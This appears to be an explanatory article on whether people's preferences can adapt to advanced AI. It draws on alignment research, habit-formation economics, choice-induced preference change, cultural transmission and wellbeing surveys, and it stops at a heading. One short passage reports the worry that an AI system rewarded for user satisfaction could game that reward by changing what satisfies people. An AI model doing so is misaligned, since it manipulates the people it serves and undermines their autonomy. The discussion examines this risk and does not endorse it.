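# Can human preferences adapt so that people fare well in a world with advanced AI?

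## What does it mean for preferences to adapt to a world with advanced AI?

Preference adaptation is a change in what people want that follows a change in their circumstances. It comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems can now do much of the work that people rely on for income and self-worth. One response is to slow or steer the technology so that people can still get what they want now. Another is for people to come to want things that a world with advanced AI can give them, and to live well by that new standard. Economists and psychologists study how preferences adapt, and philosophers ask when the change is good for the person. Preference adaptation also matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because most work in that field starts from the preferences people already have.

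A hypothetical translator has spent twenty years learning to translate novels and contracts from Portuguese into English. An AI system now produces translations that her clients cannot tell from hers, at almost no cost. For a while she still wants good commissions and the respect of editors, but she gets less of both. Five years later she teaches Portuguese to adults, runs a reading group, and seldom thinks about commissions. When an old colleague asks, she says her life is going well. Several different things may have changed in her, and everyday talk of "adapting" does not distinguish between them.

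### Preferences, values and the standards people judge by

A preference is a ranking of one option or way of life above another. A person may show it in what she chooses, what she says, or what she endorses after thinking it over, and these can conflict. The translator might accept work correcting machine drafts, say that she would rather translate poetry, and decide on reflection that she ought to leave the trade. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel to distinguish several possible aims for an AI system. It could do what a person's behaviour reveals that she prefers, what she would want if she were rational and informed, or what is objectively in her interest. They find fault with each. People choose things that harm them, and because preferences adapt, their choices are an unreliable guide to what they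 want or deserve. Informed preferences avoid some of these problems, but researchers can't observe them directly and have to apply a corrective filter to the choices people make.

Values are more basic than preferences. Shen and colleagues follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in defining a value as a belief about desirable ends or ways of acting that holds across situations and guides a person's choices and judgments. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. The translator used to prefer translating to teaching, partly because she cared about exactness and about giving readers a book they could not otherwise read. If she now prefers teaching for the sake of those same things, her preference has changed but her values have not. If she no longer cares about exactness, her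 values have changed too, which is a larger change.

Her evaluative framework may also have shifted. This is the set of social roles, categories and standards of comparison by which a person judges how life is going. For twenty years she judged hers as a translator, against other translators. She could change this framework without changing any of her values, for instance by no longer comparing her output with a machine's. Wellbeing, by contrast, is how well her life actually goes for her. Philosophers disagree about whether that depends on how life feels, on whether she gets what she prefers, or on goods that count whatever she thinks of them. The disagreement matters here because if wellbeing consists in getting what one prefers, a person who changes her preferences also changes the standard for her own wellbeing.

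Economists call preferences endogenous when people use them to judge the same institutions, technology and choices that helped form them. The translator's liking for her new life is endogenous because a world with AI translation helped form it, and she now uses it to judge that world. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. In the first bad year, the translator might have wished to care less about commissions, or dreaded becoming someone who did not care about them.

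### The usual picture: fitting the machine to the person

Alignment research has mostly treated human preferences as fixed and tried to fit AI to them. Shen and colleagues trace the alignment problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His warning presupposes that people already have desires that the machine should match.

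The best-known modern technique works on the same plan. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs from an AI system and say which is better. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which outputs people will favour, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly on it. To get from choices to a reward, researchers need a model of how people choose. The most common one in this field gives the probability that a person picks option *c* as

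P(*c*) ∝ exp(β E[U(*c*)])

Here U is the person's utility function, a number for how much she prefers each outcome; E is the expected value, needed because outcomes are uncertain; and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. The formula allows for mistakes but not for changes in her preferences, because U does not depend on time or on anything the AI system did to her earlier.

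Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the wider approach "preferentist" and object that it treats preferences as unaffected by time or by other people. They grant that this does little harm over short periods and in narrow tasks. A program that helps the translator plan a trip doesn't need to account for how she might change in five years. They also point out that RLHF, as developers practise it, seldom captures anyone's preferences about life, because raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, which is closer to applying a standard than to reporting a wish. So the assumption of fixed preferences does its harm in a general-purpose assistant that serves one person for years and in every part of her life.

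Designers can partly fix this by supposing that the person has stable underlying preferences which she is still discovering, and having the system aim at what she would want if she knew more. That works for the translator if she tries teaching and discovers that she would always have enjoyed it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it fails for what they call genuine value change, where her preferences drift, she deliberately takes up a new way of life, or she adjusts to an oppressive or addictive environment. In such cases her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones, and more information will not settle which the system should serve.

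Adaptation partly reverses this fit, because people also change to suit AI systems or the world those systems have made. AI systems must still fit people in some ways, since a system that deceives its users or ignores their instructions is no better for having adaptable users. A common complaint now is that alignment research only considers how to change AI. *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2025), for example, describes existing work as mostly AI-centred, static and unidirectional. There is less agreement on what to do about this, and proposals differ greatly in how much of a person they would change.

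### Four versions of the proposal

In the weakest version of adaptation, people learn new skills and habits but still want the same things. In a stronger version, they also revise what they count as a good life. A third version adds institutions, such as schools and employment services, that deliberately help people make these changes. In the strongest, people redesign their desires directly. The versions are ordered by how far someone sets out to change what a person wants, and any of them could apply to the translator.

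**New skills and habits.** Most of the research concerns this kind of adaptation. For a 2024 review, Shen and colleagues selected 411 of 34,213 publications in human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning, dated between January 2019 and January 2024. They divided the field into "aligning AI to humans" and "aligning humans to AI". In *Position*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Shen, Knearem and colleagues describe aligning humans to AI as support for cognitive, behavioural and societal adaptation.

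The studies grouped under the phrase "aligning humans" are less drastic than it suggests. The cognitive studies examine how people learn what AI systems can do, understand their explanations, and trust them neither too much nor too little. The behavioural and societal studies cover delegating tasks to AI systems, learning from AI tutors, and the effects on work, education and regulation. A translator who adapted in these ways would get good at catching errors in machine drafts and would know when not to intervene. Hardly any of this would give her new goals. Shen and colleagues expect human values to change as people use AI, but the main lesson they draw is that developers should forecast the changes and keep their systems up to date.

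*Co-Alignment* (2025) shows the same limit in mathematical form. In its model, a human and an AI system each observe part of a situation, exchange messages, and follow a policy, which is a rule that turns observations and messages into actions. Both can adapt their policies to maximise cumulative reward while staying in cognitive alignment, but this learning does not change the reward itself. The human therefore gets better at working with a partner without coming to want anything different.

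The evidence also has a gap that matters for the translator. Shen and colleagues report that most studies of collaboration assumed an AI assistant less capable than its user, and they list work alongside systems of similar or greater ability as underexplored. Their sample ends in January 2024, and that assumption was easier to make then. They name loss of purpose among the harms that future research should help people avoid. That fairly describes the translator's first bad year, and better prompting would not have fixed it.

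**A revised idea of the good life.** The translator changes her values or her framework for evaluating her life, and now judges it as a teacher and neighbour rather than as a professional. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss something close to this. They observe that people can change their values voluntarily, as when someone practises an art form in order to appreciate it better. They also say that a good AI assistant should let a person's values grow and change, through exploration, reflection and even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. They do not argue that people ought to revise their values because AI has arrived, and that does not follow from their view of assistants.

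Their account also shows how such help could go wrong. Preferences are often incomplete. The translator may not yet have ranked teaching, retraining as a nurse and living on less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that systems programmed to treat particular careers as best could steer people into them. They think a good assistant would inform her choice and stay agnostic about which option is best. This seems right, but it would be hard for an assistant that talks with her every day for five years not to influence what she ends up preferring.

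**Institutional help.** In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, a mid-2026 essay in Noema magazine, Glen Weyl and Chris White of Microsoft Research and the University of Chicago sociologist James Evans argue that alignment has a neglected other side, which they call "reverse alignment". They mean an "ambitious creation and redesign" of the institutions, norms, skills and rules of governance that a society needs if it is to use AI safely and spread the gains. (The "reverse alignment problem" in *The message hidden within the pattern* is a different idea.) They say that even a perfectly aligned system could do serious harm in a society unprepared for it, and that spending on preparation is a tiny fraction of spending on capability.

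Their section on work applies well to the translator. American unemployment insurance and workforce agencies developed to handle mass layoffs at a single employer. AI takes over a few tasks at a time across many employers, so a freelancer whose commissions decline over three years never experiences the event that would trigger help. Weyl and colleagues want detailed credentials that workers can carry across state lines and that employers can understand without relying on a degree as shorthand. They also want local colleges to adjust their courses as tasks change. At an online event in August 2026, which RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment* summarises, their co-author Galen Hines-Pierce called a degree "a one-shot encoding of a person". The translator's degree certifies that she can translate, but an employer can't tell from it that she can also explain the subjunctive to a class of adults.

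The historical case for the programme is only suggestive. Weyl and colleagues point to Progressive Era reforms in the United States, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, the early internet, India's digital identity and payment system, and Taiwan's online consultations. They chose these mostly as examples of success, although they concede that failures in India's identity checks denied food rations and pensions to some of the most vulnerable, and that most "smart city" coalitions struggled to deliver. The examples show that societies can build new institutions around a new technology, but none includes evidence on how people who lost a trade later judged their lives. A persistent minority at the August event also preferred forms of organising that do not depend on advanced computing at all.

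Strictly, the essay proposes changing institutions and letting people choose their own ends. But if institutions shape what people want, it is hard to change institutions without also influencing those ends. More people will come to care about reading groups in a town that funds evening classes and keeps its library open than in a town that does neither, even if nobody intended that.

**Redesigned desires.** In the last version, the translator would decide what it would be best for her to want and then bring it about directly, with a drug or some future intervention on the brain, rather than slowly through practice and circumstance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has explored this possibility. She would be acting on a meta-preference. The closest idea in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is the voluntary value change just mentioned, but it differs considerably. Someone who takes up the cello hoping to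 come to love it can find after a year that she doesn't, and stop. If she had used a drug to make herself love it first, she would have removed the reaction that could have shown her she was wrong.

### Reasons for the proposal, and two worries

The main argument for taking adaptation seriously is that preferences have always changed with technology. Shen and colleagues cite Kerstin Dautenhahn and co-authors, who hold that using technology changes how people think and the surroundings they live in, and that these changes then shape the next technology. The translator's old ambitions are an example, since nobody could have wanted a career of commissions from publishers before there were printing presses and a market in books. She has no original, technology-free preferences that an AI system could protect. This argument suggests that change is normal, but it doesn't show how often the change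 was for the better.

Freezing preferences can also do harm. If an AI system served the translator according to what she wanted in the year commissions became scarce, it would keep finding her ever worse-paid translation work and would treat her teaching as a distraction. She would go on failing by a standard she might otherwise have outgrown. The harm is greater for people whose present preferences reflect bad conditions. Someone who has learned to expect little will ask for little, and a system that keeps acting on those requests helps keep her in those conditions. Across a society, the same mechanism could produce lock-in, where present values become so entrenched that they block later improvement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accordingly hold that a good assistant avoids restricting a person's values as well as manipulating them.

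Neither reason supports every kind of change, and two worries become more serious as the proposal gets stronger. The first is manipulation. If developers reward an AI system for satisfying people, it may score best by changing what satisfies them. Researchers have formalised this possibility as the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), in which the system's actions can change the person's reward function. The second is loss of autonomy. The translator may have stopped wanting commissions only because she could not get any, in which case her saying that her life is going well is weak evidence that she would have chosen it.

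## How do preferences change, and how fast?

Several processes could explain why, over about five years, the translator stopped caring about commissions. She may have got used to a lower income or built up a new skill. The jobs and rules around her may also have changed what she values. Across a population, preferences also change because children do not always take after their parents, but this takes far longer than one career.

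### Habit formation

In economics, habit formation means that a person judges her current consumption against her past consumption. Overland, Carroll and Weil (2000) used this idea in *Saving and Growth with Habit Formation* to explain why fast-growing countries save so much. In the standard theory, people in such countries should save less because they know they will be richer later. But if they judge their spending against a "habit stock" of past consumption, they may be slow to spend new income, so growth can raise saving.

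A common form of the utility function is

U = (c / h^γ)^(1−σ) / (1−σ)

Here c is present consumption, h is the habit stock, and σ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The parameter γ sets how much the past matters. As *An Optimising Model for Monetary Policy Analysis* (1998) explains, γ = 0 gives the standard theory, and at γ = 1 only consumption relative to past consumption matters. The habit stock moves towards actual consumption by some fraction λ of the gap each year:

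h(next year) = h + λ(c − h)

Suppose the translator has consumed 100 units a year for a long time, so that h is also 100. Her consumption then falls to 70 and stays there. With γ and λ both at 0.5, the part of the formula that matters is c/√h, which changes like this:

| | Consumption (c) | Standard (h) | c/√h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 100 | 100 | 10.0 |
| First year | 70 | 100 | 7.0 |
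| Second year | 70 | 85 | 7.6 |
| Third year | 70 | 77.5 | 8.0 |
| Long run | 70 | 70 | 8.4 |

She recovers a little under half of the initial loss without earning any more. Gains also shrink over time. If her consumption had risen to 130, the figure would have jumped to 13.0 and then settled at 11.4.

How much people adjust depends on γ, and estimates of it vary widely. *Habit formation in consumption* (Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova, 2017) collected 597 estimates from 81 studies and found a mean of 0.4. Studies of whole economies gave 0.6 on average, while studies of households or individuals gave 0.1. Many economists subtract the habit instead of dividing by it, so these figures apply only roughly to the formula above. At 0.6, the translator's 30% loss would shrink to about 13% in the long run, but at 0.1 it would shrink only to about 27%. The household figure seems the better guide to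 what happens to a person, so people may hardly get used to having less.

The model also covers only spending, not whether she misses her work. A lower standard differs from hedonic adaptation, in which felt wellbeing recovers.

### Do tastes change, or only skills?

In this example, only h changed, not the translator's utility function. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, generalised this kind of explanation. They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes.

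To make this work they redefined what people want. On their account a household does not want concert tickets for their own sake. It wants music appreciation, which it produces from its time, its skill and the things it buys. In their example

U = U(M, Z), where M = M(t, S)

In Stigler and Becker's model, listening to music builds "consumption capital", the training and experience that make later listening more rewarding. An hour of music therefore gives an experienced listener more appreciation than it gives a beginner, so each unit of appreciation takes her less time and she consumes more of it. Stigler and Becker would describe this as a fall in the price of music appreciation, where most people would say that she has acquired a taste for music.

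Heroin use, by contrast, reduces the stock of capital, so the same dose later produces less euphoria and the price of euphoria rises. People usually buy less of something when its price goes up. But if a user's demand for euphoria barely responds to price, he takes more heroin and gets less euphoria. Stigler and Becker conclude that this insensitivity to price causes the addiction, whereas others had thought the addiction caused the insensitivity.

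Stigler and Becker's account of age applies to people who lose a trade. After a permanent change in the environment, the young usually change their behaviour more than the old. Stigler and Becker think the two groups may want exactly the same things. Older people have skills suited to the old environment and fewer years to earn a return on new ones, which could explain the difference without the common assumption that the young are more flexible. A translator who loses her trade at sixty may have five years to recover the cost of retraining, rather than the decades she would have at thirty. At either age, it makes sense to wait if she believes the slump is temporary.

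Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis that tastes are stable "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by how useful it is. An article in Mises Daily objects that they have ruled out changes of taste by definition, since they can describe any such change as a change in consumption capital, the skills and experience people build up through past consumption. The objection has force because nobody can observe consumption capital directly, but some of their predictions could still turn out false. A tax should have little effect on how much addicts use a harmful addictive good, and a large effect on their use of a beneficial one. And if age matters only through skills and remaining years, an older person with few skills to lose and many years ahead should adapt as readily as a younger one.

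To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher would need to find someone whose wants changed while her skills, information, prices and prospects stayed the same. Suppose a publisher offers the translator her old commissions at the old rates. If she accepts, her tastes probably never changed and she had only lost the opportunity. If she declines, her tastes may have changed, but Stigler and Becker can still argue that five years of teaching have made her better at it, so an hour of teaching is now worth more to her.

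Survey evidence has the same weakness. *Demand*, a handbook chapter on the economics of culture, includes Italian data in which people who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while non-musicians mostly listen to popular music. Practice may have given the musicians the skill to enjoy more kinds of music, or people who already liked many kinds may have been more likely to take up musical activities. A cleaner test would use people who have had no chance to practise anything.

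### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Psychologists have studied whether choosing something changes how much people like it since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. Participants usually rank a set of goods, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank them all again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected item to fall, a pattern psychologists call spreading. They traditionally explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. On this account, someone who has just turned down a picture she half likes can ease the discomfort by deciding that she never liked it much.

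*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) argues that the experiment would produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. A ranking is an imperfect measure of what someone likes, and her choice adds information. If she ranks a Monet seventh and a Chagall ninth, and then chooses the Chagall, she probably liked the Chagall more than her ranking suggested. She will probably rank it higher the second time, whether she makes the choice before or after that ranking.

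Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of people choose the item they first ranked seventh over the one they ranked ninth, and that the average gap between the two items across everyone is still two places in the second ranking. Those who chose the seventh item tend to like it more, so say their average gap is three places. The other 30% must then put the ninth item about 0.3 places ahead, on average, for the overall gap to stay at two. The usual method measures spread as the change in the gap in favor of the chosen item, so it gives the first group a spread of 1 and the second a spread of about 2.3. The average spread is 1.4, although no one's preferences have changed.

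To check this, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose after it. The spread was 2.20 places for those who chose first and 1.75 for those who had not yet chosen, and the difference was not statistically significant. So most of the spreading could not have come from the choice. In a second study, 100 people knew they would get the print they chose. The spreads were 1.94 and 0.94, and the difference just missed statistical significance (p = .06), so the choice may have had a real effect of about one place.

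In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi later said that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was incorrect as stated, although it could be partly recovered. They also noted that researchers had found spreading in "blind" choices, which should reveal nothing about what the person already likes. But the results of the two print experiments don't depend on the proof, and later researchers redesigned their studies to deal with the problem.

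Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 of these corrected studies, with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), which is small to medium by the usual conventions, and no sign that publication bias explained it. Their meta-analysis is the best evidence that choosing changes preferences.

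In an experiment with real money, *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) found no evidence that choosing or rejecting an option changes people's later preference for it. Participants first chose between a target lottery and an alternative randomly set to be plainly better or plainly worse, so chance determined whether they chose or rejected the target. They then chose between the target and a third lottery, neither of which was clearly better. Across eight such pairs, people who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times on average, and people who had earlier rejected them picked them 6.02 times. The analysis covered 586 people and excluded 132 others who had picked an obviously worse lottery at least once.

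The two results are compatible. Nobody feels torn about turning down a plainly worse lottery, so the experiment gave people no dissonance to reduce. A lottery also has stated odds and prizes, so people have less to make up their minds about than they do with a picture. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys the research and similarly concludes that choice changes preferences most often when they were weak or uncertain to begin with. That would apply to the translator when she was undecided between teaching and nursing, but probably not to her attachment to translation, which she had held for twenty years.

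It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one early study in which spreading held steady for thirty minutes and another in which it had disappeared by ninety. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports an experiment in Singapore in which researchers secretly switched which face people had chosen and, two weeks later, found no difference in how attractive people rated the faces. But Tali Sharot and colleagues reported changes lasting more than two years. Given these mixed results, a single choice seems a poor explanation for a lasting change in what someone wants. It may matter more for what it leads to, since a person who chooses teaching then spends years practising it. Past investment, such as twenty years of translating, can also hold people back. Kanwal and Tran cite research on the sunk-cost effect,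 in which people persist with a failing course because of what they have already put into it.

### Institutions

The rules people work under, which they usually don't choose, can change what they care about. In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), the economist Samuel Bowles surveyed the evidence and argued that markets and other economic institutions affect people's values, tastes and personalities as well as allocating goods. These institutions affect how people understand a situation, which norms survive, and what people learn from their daily tasks.

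One of his examples comes from the sociologist Melvin Kohn, who studied work and parenting with colleagues in several countries. Parents whose jobs let them use their own judgment tended to value self-direction in their children, while parents who worked under close supervision put more weight on obedience. Kohn's explanation was that people apply what they learn at work to the rest of life. If he was right, an employer who reorganises an office also influences what its workers teach their children.

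The difficulty is that independent-minded people may look for independent jobs. Kohn and Carmi Schooler tried to address this by interviewing some of the same American men again ten years later, and concluded that the jobs and the men's independence of mind influenced each other. This is better evidence than a single survey, but they still had to use statistical models to separate the two effects because nobody had assigned the men to their jobs at random.

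For the translator, this means the terms of her new job matter as well as its subject. As a freelancer, she decided how to work. If she now teaches from a fixed syllabus under frequent inspection, she may gradually come to care less about independence, even if she took the job for other reasons. A survey of people's satisfaction with a new institution may therefore partly measure how much the institution has already changed their preferences.

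Such changes in adults do not by themselves amount to a change in a whole society. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people's core values reflect the conditions of their early life. On his view, a society's values change mainly because younger generations replace older ones, so its future values depend heavily on what children learn and from whom.

### Transmission from parents to children

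*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier, 2001) models how preferences pass from one generation to the next. Suppose a share q of adults regard paid work as central to a good life and the rest do not. Each parent tries to pass on his or her own view. The probability of success, which represents the parent's effort, is d₁ for parents who regard paid work as central and d₂ for the others. If a parent fails, the child picks up the view of an adult chosen at random from the population.

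Children come to hold paid work central in two ways. Some have parents who hold that view, and either take it directly from them or pick it up from another adult. Others have parents who do not hold it, but pick it up elsewhere. Adding the two groups gives the next generation's share:

q(next) = q[d₁ + (1 − d₁)q] + (1 − q)(1 − d₂)q

This simplifies to

change in q = q(1 − q)(d₁ − d₂)

If both groups make the same effort, nothing changes. Change is slow when nearly everyone agrees, because the term q(1 − q) is then close to zero. The term is largest when the population is evenly divided.

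Suppose 80% of adults see paid work as central and make an effort of 0.2, while the other 20% make an effort of 0.4. In the first generation the change is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.032, so the share falls to 76.8%. Over the next five generations it falls to 73.2%, 69.3%, 65.1%, 60.5% and 55.7%. After seven generations, or roughly two centuries, 50.8% still see paid work as central, even though the minority made twice the effort throughout.

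That calculation holds efforts constant, but in the full model parents choose how hard to try. Parents in a large majority can rely on neighbours and teachers to pass on their view, so they make less effort. Parents in a minority cannot, and try harder. In a simple version, where the cost of effort rises with its square, each parent's effort is proportional to the share of people who hold the other view:

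d₁ = a(1 − q), d₂ = bq

Here a and b measure how much each kind of parent minds having a child with the other view. To match the starting efforts of 0.2 and 0.4 when q is 0.8, a must be 1 and b must be 0.5. The first generation then changes as before. But as the majority shrinks, its members try harder and the minority tries less. After seven generations the majority's share is about 68% instead of 51%, and it settles at two thirds, where both groups make the same effort. With constant efforts it would have kept falling towards zero.

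This helps explain why minority religions and languages can last for centuries among much larger populations. It is less useful for forecasting attitudes to work, because the model assumes that children learn only from adults and that the two groups' concerns, a and b, never change. If paid work became much scarcer, parents might stop wanting their children to build a life around it, and the share could fall faster than either calculation suggests.

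### How fast these changes happen, and how well people foresee them

Some preferences change within an hour. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* describes an experiment in which people chose between the same pairs of snacks twice in one session. The further apart the two choices were, the less likely people were to pick the same snack again. Changes this quick may be fluctuations that don't add up to a lasting shift.

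A spending standard can adjust over months or a few years. Acquiring a skill often takes years, and so does absorbing the lessons of a new job. Cultural transmission is slower still, because it needs a new generation for each step. If a technology removes an occupation in five years, most of the people affected will already be adults with settled values, and what their grandchildren learn to want will not help them. They have to rely on the faster mechanisms, and the evidence that those mechanisms can change a strongly held aim is fairly thin. (AI systems may themselves alter these speeds.)

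People also seem to underestimate how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson called this "the end of history illusion" in a 2013 paper of that name. In six studies with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, they asked some participants how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. They compared, for example, the predictions of 20-year-olds with the memories of 30-year-olds, since both groups were describing the same decade of life. At each age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. This held for personality, core values, and preferences such as favourite music and best friend.

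"The End of History Illusion" suggests that people find it easier to remember how they used to be than to imagine how they might become, and that they take the difficulty of imagining a change as a sign that it is unlikely. The translator might have made this mistake in her first bad year. If she couldn't imagine herself not caring about commissions, she could have concluded that she would always care about them, and paid too much to stay in the trade.

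The study has two weaknesses: it compared different people at one time instead of following the same people for ten years, and its result therefore depends partly on how well the older group remembered the past. It included favourites partly because people should remember a favourite band more reliably than how conscientious they used to be.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised the other problem. Suppose someone rates herself 4 on a scale of extraversion and thinks she is equally likely to be a 3 or a 5 in ten years. Her best single guess is 4, which the researchers would count as predicting no change, although she expects to change by one point. Yes-or-no questions about favourites have the same problem. If everyone in a group correctly believes they have a 40% chance of having a new favourite band in ten years, each of them should answer that it will probably be the same. The group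 then predicts no change and 40% of its members change, even though they all judged their chances correctly. A better study would ask people how likely they are to change, then return to the same people ten years later.

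## Did people who had to adapt in the past end up faring well?

The best evidence comes from yearly surveys of the same people, which let researchers compare a person's answers before and after she loses a job, a spouse or her health. In most of these surveys, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives, all things considered, from 0 to 10. Suppose the translator answered 7 before AI translation arrived, 5 in her first bad year and 7 again five years later. These answers could come from four quite different histories, so they don't show by themselves that she adapted.

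### What a recovering score can mean

Her felt wellbeing may have recovered through hedonic adaptation, as the bad news came to upset her less, her attention moved elsewhere, and she filled her days with things she enjoys. This can happen while she still wants everything she used to want. Alternatively, her preferences may have changed, so that she now wants the life she has. She may also only be coping, having built a bearable life that she would leave immediately if the commissions came back. Or only her score may have recovered, because she uses the scale differently. She used to give a 7 to a good year for a working translator, and now she gives it to a good year for someone whose trade has gone.

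It is hard to tell whether people have come to want more or have only changed what they mean by words like "good". In 1971 the economist Bernard van Praag found that the more people had earned in the past, the more income they needed before they would call it "good" or "sufficient". Either change could explain their answers.

Researchers can at least measure people's feelings separately from their judgments about their lives. To measure feelings, they signal people at random moments and ask about their mood, or ask them to reconstruct the previous day episode by episode. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2021), in *Happiness, Work, and Identity*, explain why these measures can differ from life satisfaction. To judge their life as a whole, people have to choose criteria for a good life and compare their own life with them, which they seldom do during everyday activities such as cooking dinner.

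Long-term unemployed people can adapt in how they feel from day to day without adapting in how satisfied they are with their lives. In a German study by Andreas Knabe and others, they felt sadder than employed people during similar activities but spent more of the day on activities that people enjoy, so their emotions over the whole day were about as good. They still reported much lower satisfaction with their lives than employed people did.

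It is harder to distinguish a changed preference from coping, because almost no study of job loss can include a test like the publisher's offer to the translator. The panel results below mostly concern how people judge their lives as a whole, and they don't show whether feeling satisfied is enough for a life to go well.

### Unemployment, bereavement, disability and lottery wins

*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) compared how people adapted to six events, using twenty years of interviews from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large national survey. The main sample had more than 130,000 yearly observations of West Germans aged 16 to 60, among whom 1,087 men and 1,019 women became unemployed. The study compared each person's life satisfaction at different times, so the results don't merely reflect a tendency of unhappy people to lose their jobs.

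For those who stayed unemployed, the effects on life satisfaction, in points on the 0 to 10 scale, were as follows:

| Time unemployed | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.76 | −0.53 |
| 1 to 2 years | −0.78 | −0.34 |
| 2 to 3 years | −0.59 | −0.34 |
| 3 to 4 years | −0.67 | −0.49 |
| 4 to 5 years | −0.85 | −0.34 (not significant) |
| 5 years or more | −0.52 | −0.15 (not significant) |

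These figures compare unemployment with being outside the labour force, holding income and health constant. Compared with having a job, the loss in the first year was about one point for men. Men showed little sign of adapting. Women may have adapted somewhat, but so few stayed unemployed for more than four years that the last two estimates are very uncertain.

People adapted to the other events. Widowhood caused the largest initial drop of the six, but most of that drop was gone after two years. Clark and colleagues also could not reject full adaptation to marriage, divorce, the birth of a child or being laid off. People get over a layoff but not unemployment because a layoff is a single event, and many people who are laid off soon find other work. The table leaves those people out. Satisfaction usually jumped when someone found a job, and the researchers counted the jump as an effect of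 employment, not adaptation.

The translator found other work, so in these data she resembles someone who returned to employment more than someone who learned to live without it. The results are discouraging mainly for a future in which people cannot find another job.

Men's satisfaction was already lower up to four years before they became unemployed. If people who expect AI to replace them react the same way, some of the harm will occur while they still have their jobs, and a survey that begins when they lose those jobs will miss it.

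Disability is a harder test of adaptation because people usually cannot get their old lives back. The psychologist Richard Lucas studied 679 people in one national panel and 272 in another who had acquired a long-term disability. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, and they regained little of it in the following years. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) estimated a larger recovery, about 30% to 50% of the loss depending on the severity of the disability, though they called their calculations illustrative.

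They also contradict the popular belief that circumstances hardly affect happiness in the long run, which many readers took from a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and two colleagues. The study compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 others. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, and the injured people rated themselves above the middle of the scale. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* points out, these readers overlooked that the injured people were still significantly less happy than everyone else. The study also interviewed people only once. If people who take physical risks tend to be cheerful to begin with, the injured people may have lost more happiness than a comparison with strangers can show.

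The study's finding about lottery winners has not held up well either. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, 2020) surveyed a much larger group of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared players who had the same chance of winning. Those who won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect did not fade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. So money can have a lasting effect on how people judge their lives, which is relevant to any plan to compensate people for lost work. The comparison is limited, though, because the winners' neighbours had not won, and people did not think less of the winners for having money they hadn't worked for.

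### Why people don't get used to unemployment

Lost income explains only part of the harm of unemployment. Knabe and Steffen Rätzel estimated that the remaining harm to wellbeing was equivalent to losing about 80% of former income for men and 55% for women. Standard economic theory instead predicts that someone who lost her job but kept her income would be better off, because she would gain free time.

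In the 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, a town near Vienna whose textile plant had closed. That fieldwork led her to argue that, besides pay, a job gives people a structure for the day, contact with others outside the family, regular activity, a connection to purposes larger than their own, and a status and identity. If she was right about all five, a society with less work would have to replace each of them, and a change of attitude would achieve little by itself.

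Hetschko and colleagues think that identity matters most. If the empty days were the main problem, they argue, it should show up in how unemployed people feel from hour to hour, and it mostly doesn't. They adapt a model by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, in which a person's utility has two parts:

U = V + I

V is the usual part, which depends on consumption, leisure and daily life. I is identity utility, which depends on whether she meets the norms of the social category she belongs to. For people of working age, one norm is that anyone who is able to work should have a job. Retired people have no such norm. So the model predicts that

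I(working age, no job) < I(working age, job)

and also that

I(working age, no job) < I(retirement age, no job)

Researchers can test the second inequality, which compares two people who have no job and differ only in the standard that applies to them. If it is true, an unemployed person should become more satisfied on the day she starts to count as retired, even if she spends that day just like the one before.

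### Retiring from unemployment

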